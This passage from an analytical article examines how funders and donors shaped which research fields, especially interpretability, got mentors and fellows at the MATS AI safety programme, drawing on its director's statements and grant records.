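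However, more money makes the mix more diverse only if the programme spends it that way. Mentors who applied for winter 2024-25 wanted 143 more fellows than MATS had planned for. At the $35,000 per fellow that Kidd quoted in his appeal for the following summer, the extra fellows would have cost about $5 million. If a donor had given MATS that much and MATS had funded every fellow the mentors wanted, the mix would have followed the mentors' requests. MATS was able to reduce interpretability's share that winter partly because it could not afford them all.

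### How funders' preferences reached the mentor list

In December 2023, Kidd wrote that the mentor portfolio was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders", which is the most direct public evidence that funders influenced the mix. He wanted more diverse funding so that MATS could support more speculative research.

It is less clear that the funders' influence favoured interpretability. If the main funders were reluctant to pay for speculative work, the theory of agents probably suffered most. The fellowship places it lost could have gone to evaluations or control as easily as to interpretability, some of which is also quite speculative.

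Rocket and colleagues also wrote that one reason to choose mentors before fellows was that funders' enthusiasm for particular mentors could bring in more money. MATS therefore had a reason to choose mentors that funders already admired, even if no funder asked for them. This would favour well-known researchers in any field. It would help interpretability only if funders were especially keen on its researchers.

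Kidd gave a fuller account around the start of 2026, in an interview with Jacob Haimes for the podcast *Into AI Safety*. He said that in the early days, MATS and its grant managers at Open Philanthropy talked much more about the kinds of research the funder wanted to support. MATS was unknown then, and the funder was more sceptical. Kidd did not say which kinds of research the funder preferred.

Kidd also described how MATS won Open Philanthropy's confidence. He tried to work out how the funder made its grant decisions, then built a better version of that process for choosing mentors. The committee that advises MATS on mentors includes the kind of experts Open Philanthropy would consult itself. Kidd said the funder liked this system and gave MATS more money over time.

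This worried Haimes because it sounded as if MATS chose its mentors to please its funder. Kidd rejected that description and compared MATS to a regranter, an organisation that receives money from a larger funder and decides for itself how to distribute it. He said that for at least two and a half years MATS had not consulted Coefficient Giving about its choice of mentors.

That period would have begun around mid-2023, some months before Kidd wrote that funders' preferences affected the portfolio. The two statements may still be consistent, because he may have been writing mainly about earlier cohorts or about other funders. MATS may also have tried to guess, without asking, what Open Philanthropy would like. A programme that copies its funder's way of judging research will probably reach many of the same conclusions.

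This could have helped correct the imbalance as well as cause it. If the experts Open Philanthropy trusted had come to think that interpretability had too many people, their scores would have lowered its share in winter 2024-25, and the funder's view of the field would have reached MATS through its advisers. Some advisers also worked for grantmakers, so they may have passed on funders' opinions more directly.

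MATS described a larger role for funders in one public comment. In the discussion of *MATS mentor selection*, it compared its advisers to anonymous journal reviewers and "the MATS team and our primary funders" to the editors, who can normally overrule reviewers. The comparison may have been loose, since a funder can oversee a programme by deciding whether to renew its grant, without choosing any of the mentors.

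Coefficient Giving's judgements can also affect how MATS measures its own success. MATS judges its success partly by whether its former fellows get jobs at good organisations. Kidd told Haimes that a grant from Coefficient Giving could be some evidence that an organisation is good. If MATS relied heavily on this measure, it would tend to favour fields that its main funder already supports.

MATS staff still have considerable freedom in choosing mentors. Kidd said that 275 people applied to mentor for the summer cohort he discussed with Haimes. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% by the advisers' ratings and rejected roughly the bottom 40%. About half of the mentors it accepted came from the middle group, in which staff could favour research agendas they thought deserved more support. Kidd said the staff drew up the list of these agendas themselves.

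### Donors with other priorities

In 2024, MATS also received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Craig Falls, the Foresight Institute and several people who gave through Manifund. It did not publish how much each gave. For winter 2023-24, it thanked DALHAP Investments and especially Tristan Hume. Hume was a Manifund regrantor, someone Manifund gives a budget to spend on projects they choose.

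Hume wrote on the Manifund page that MATS had impressed him, and gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow whose interpretability research had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. Hobbhahn had then co-founded Apollo Research, which is best known for its evaluations. Hume clearly valued both the interpretability work and what Hobbhahn did afterwards, and he also mentioned the quality of the people at MATS in general.

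MATS's appeal to donors listed seven recent papers involving fellows. At least four were on interpretability, including one on sparse autoencoders and one on how language models represent space and time. A field that quickly produces good papers gives a programme results to show donors. If they respond by funding more fellows under the same mentors, the field's early success can bring it more money. The Manifund donations are too small, and MATS's use of them too poorly documented, to show how far this happened.

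Some larger funders may have pushed in the opposite direction. Kidd told Haimes that funders other than Coefficient Giving had been more selective about which research they wanted MATS to support. He named Longview Philanthropy and, less confidently, the Navigation Fund. He thought they did this partly to fill the gaps that Coefficient Giving had left.

This is the closest Kidd came to describing a funder that tried to change the mix. A donor who looks for gaps would usually prefer a neglected field to one that already has many fellows. But Kidd did not say which research these donors chose, how much they gave or when. He also said they had great difficulty finding anything worthwhile that Coefficient Giving had not already funded.

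### Who paid for fellows to continue

Funders had a second chance to influence the mix after the ten weeks in Berkeley. According to MATS, fellows who wanted to join the roughly four-month extension in 2024 needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and funding from outside MATS, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.

The Long-Term Future Fund received applications from 42 of the winter 2023-24 fellows and funded 30 of them. Another five already had grants they could use. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied for the extension, so almost everyone with funding seems to have got in.

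MATS does not give the results by field, but the totals limit how much the fund could have changed the mix. If 44% of the 42 applicants worked on interpretability, as in the whole cohort, that was about 19 people. The fund rejected 12 applicants. If all 12 worked on interpretability, the field's share of the funded fellows would have fallen to 23%, and if none did, it would have risen to 63%. If applicants were equally strong across fields and the fund ignored field when judging them, the share would have stayed near 44%.

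The extension included some interpretability research. MATS gave two examples of conference deadlines that shaped fellows' work, and one was for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. This does not show whether the fund favoured the field or was trying to limit it.

The fund influenced how fellows in every field presented their research. They had to learn to explain how a project would reduce the risks from AI in terms that a grantmaker would accept. Every fellow had to write a research plan, which Rocket and colleagues designed around the fund's application form, and MATS ran workshops on applying for grants. At the start of the programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end, 82% felt confident.

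Decisions about which fellows to fund for the extension probably affect a field's output more than the number of fellows involved suggests. Most fellows left the main phase with unfinished research, and many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that others could easily judge. If a field's fellows could not get extension funding, the field would lose many of the papers it might have gained from MATS.

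Many fellows needed grants again after the extension. MATS followed up with 18 people about five months later, and a third were doing independent research. Most extension fellows had hoped to join an existing organisation, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did. At least for this small group, grantmakers may have had more influence than AI companies over what former fellows could work on next.

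Open Philanthropy later paid larger sums for extensions. In October 2024 it gave $709,567 to let up to ten mentors and fellows continue their research, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024). Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025) records $2,321,550 for extensions of projects from the winter 2024-25 cohort. Neither description limits the money to a particular field.

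When each fellow applies separately, a grantmaker can accept one project and reject another. A single grant for a whole cohort probably leaves more of these decisions to MATS. If so, Open Philanthropy gave up some of its influence over the mix at this stage. Kidd says it had also stopped discussing the choice of mentors.

### Paying for other programmes

A funder that thinks too few people work on governance can ask MATS to train more, or pay someone else to do it. The second option would leave MATS's figures unchanged. If a donor had paid for 17 governance fellows at another programme in winter 2023-24, interpretability would still have had 44% of the places at MATS, but 35% across the two programmes.

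MATS's mix is therefore a poor guide to what its funders wanted for the whole field. ERA and GovAI were already training governance researchers, so a funder had less reason to press MATS, a mainly technical programme, to do the same. Kidd also told Haimes that Coefficient Giving's teams have very different mandates. One team could support MATS because it trained good technical researchers while another paid for policy work elsewhere.

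In the comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, Akash, the commenter from AI policy, suggested that MATS's staff, leaders or funders might not want a large shift towards governance. But Akash thought a funder should probably push for one, or at least ask whether preparing people to work at leading AI companies was the best use of a training programme. Kidd did not mention any pressure from funders in reply.

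Supporting other programmes has become easier as more people have offered to mentor. Kidd told Haimes that MATS turns away at least 100 mentors who meet its standards, and that for two or three years he has passed such mentors' names to as many suitable programmes as he could find. A donor who wants more research in a neglected field could pay one of these programmes to take on some of these mentors. MATS had no such list in 2023, when it accepted nearly everyone who offered to mentor.

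Kidd tried this kind of funding himself when, as a Manifund regrantor, he supported PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he encouraged it to "embrace the weird" while keeping high academic standards. He was not sure it had found the best way to choose fellows, and knew from MATS how hard it was to choose people and research topics well. He also doubted his donation would make much difference, because PIBBSS already had a large budget.
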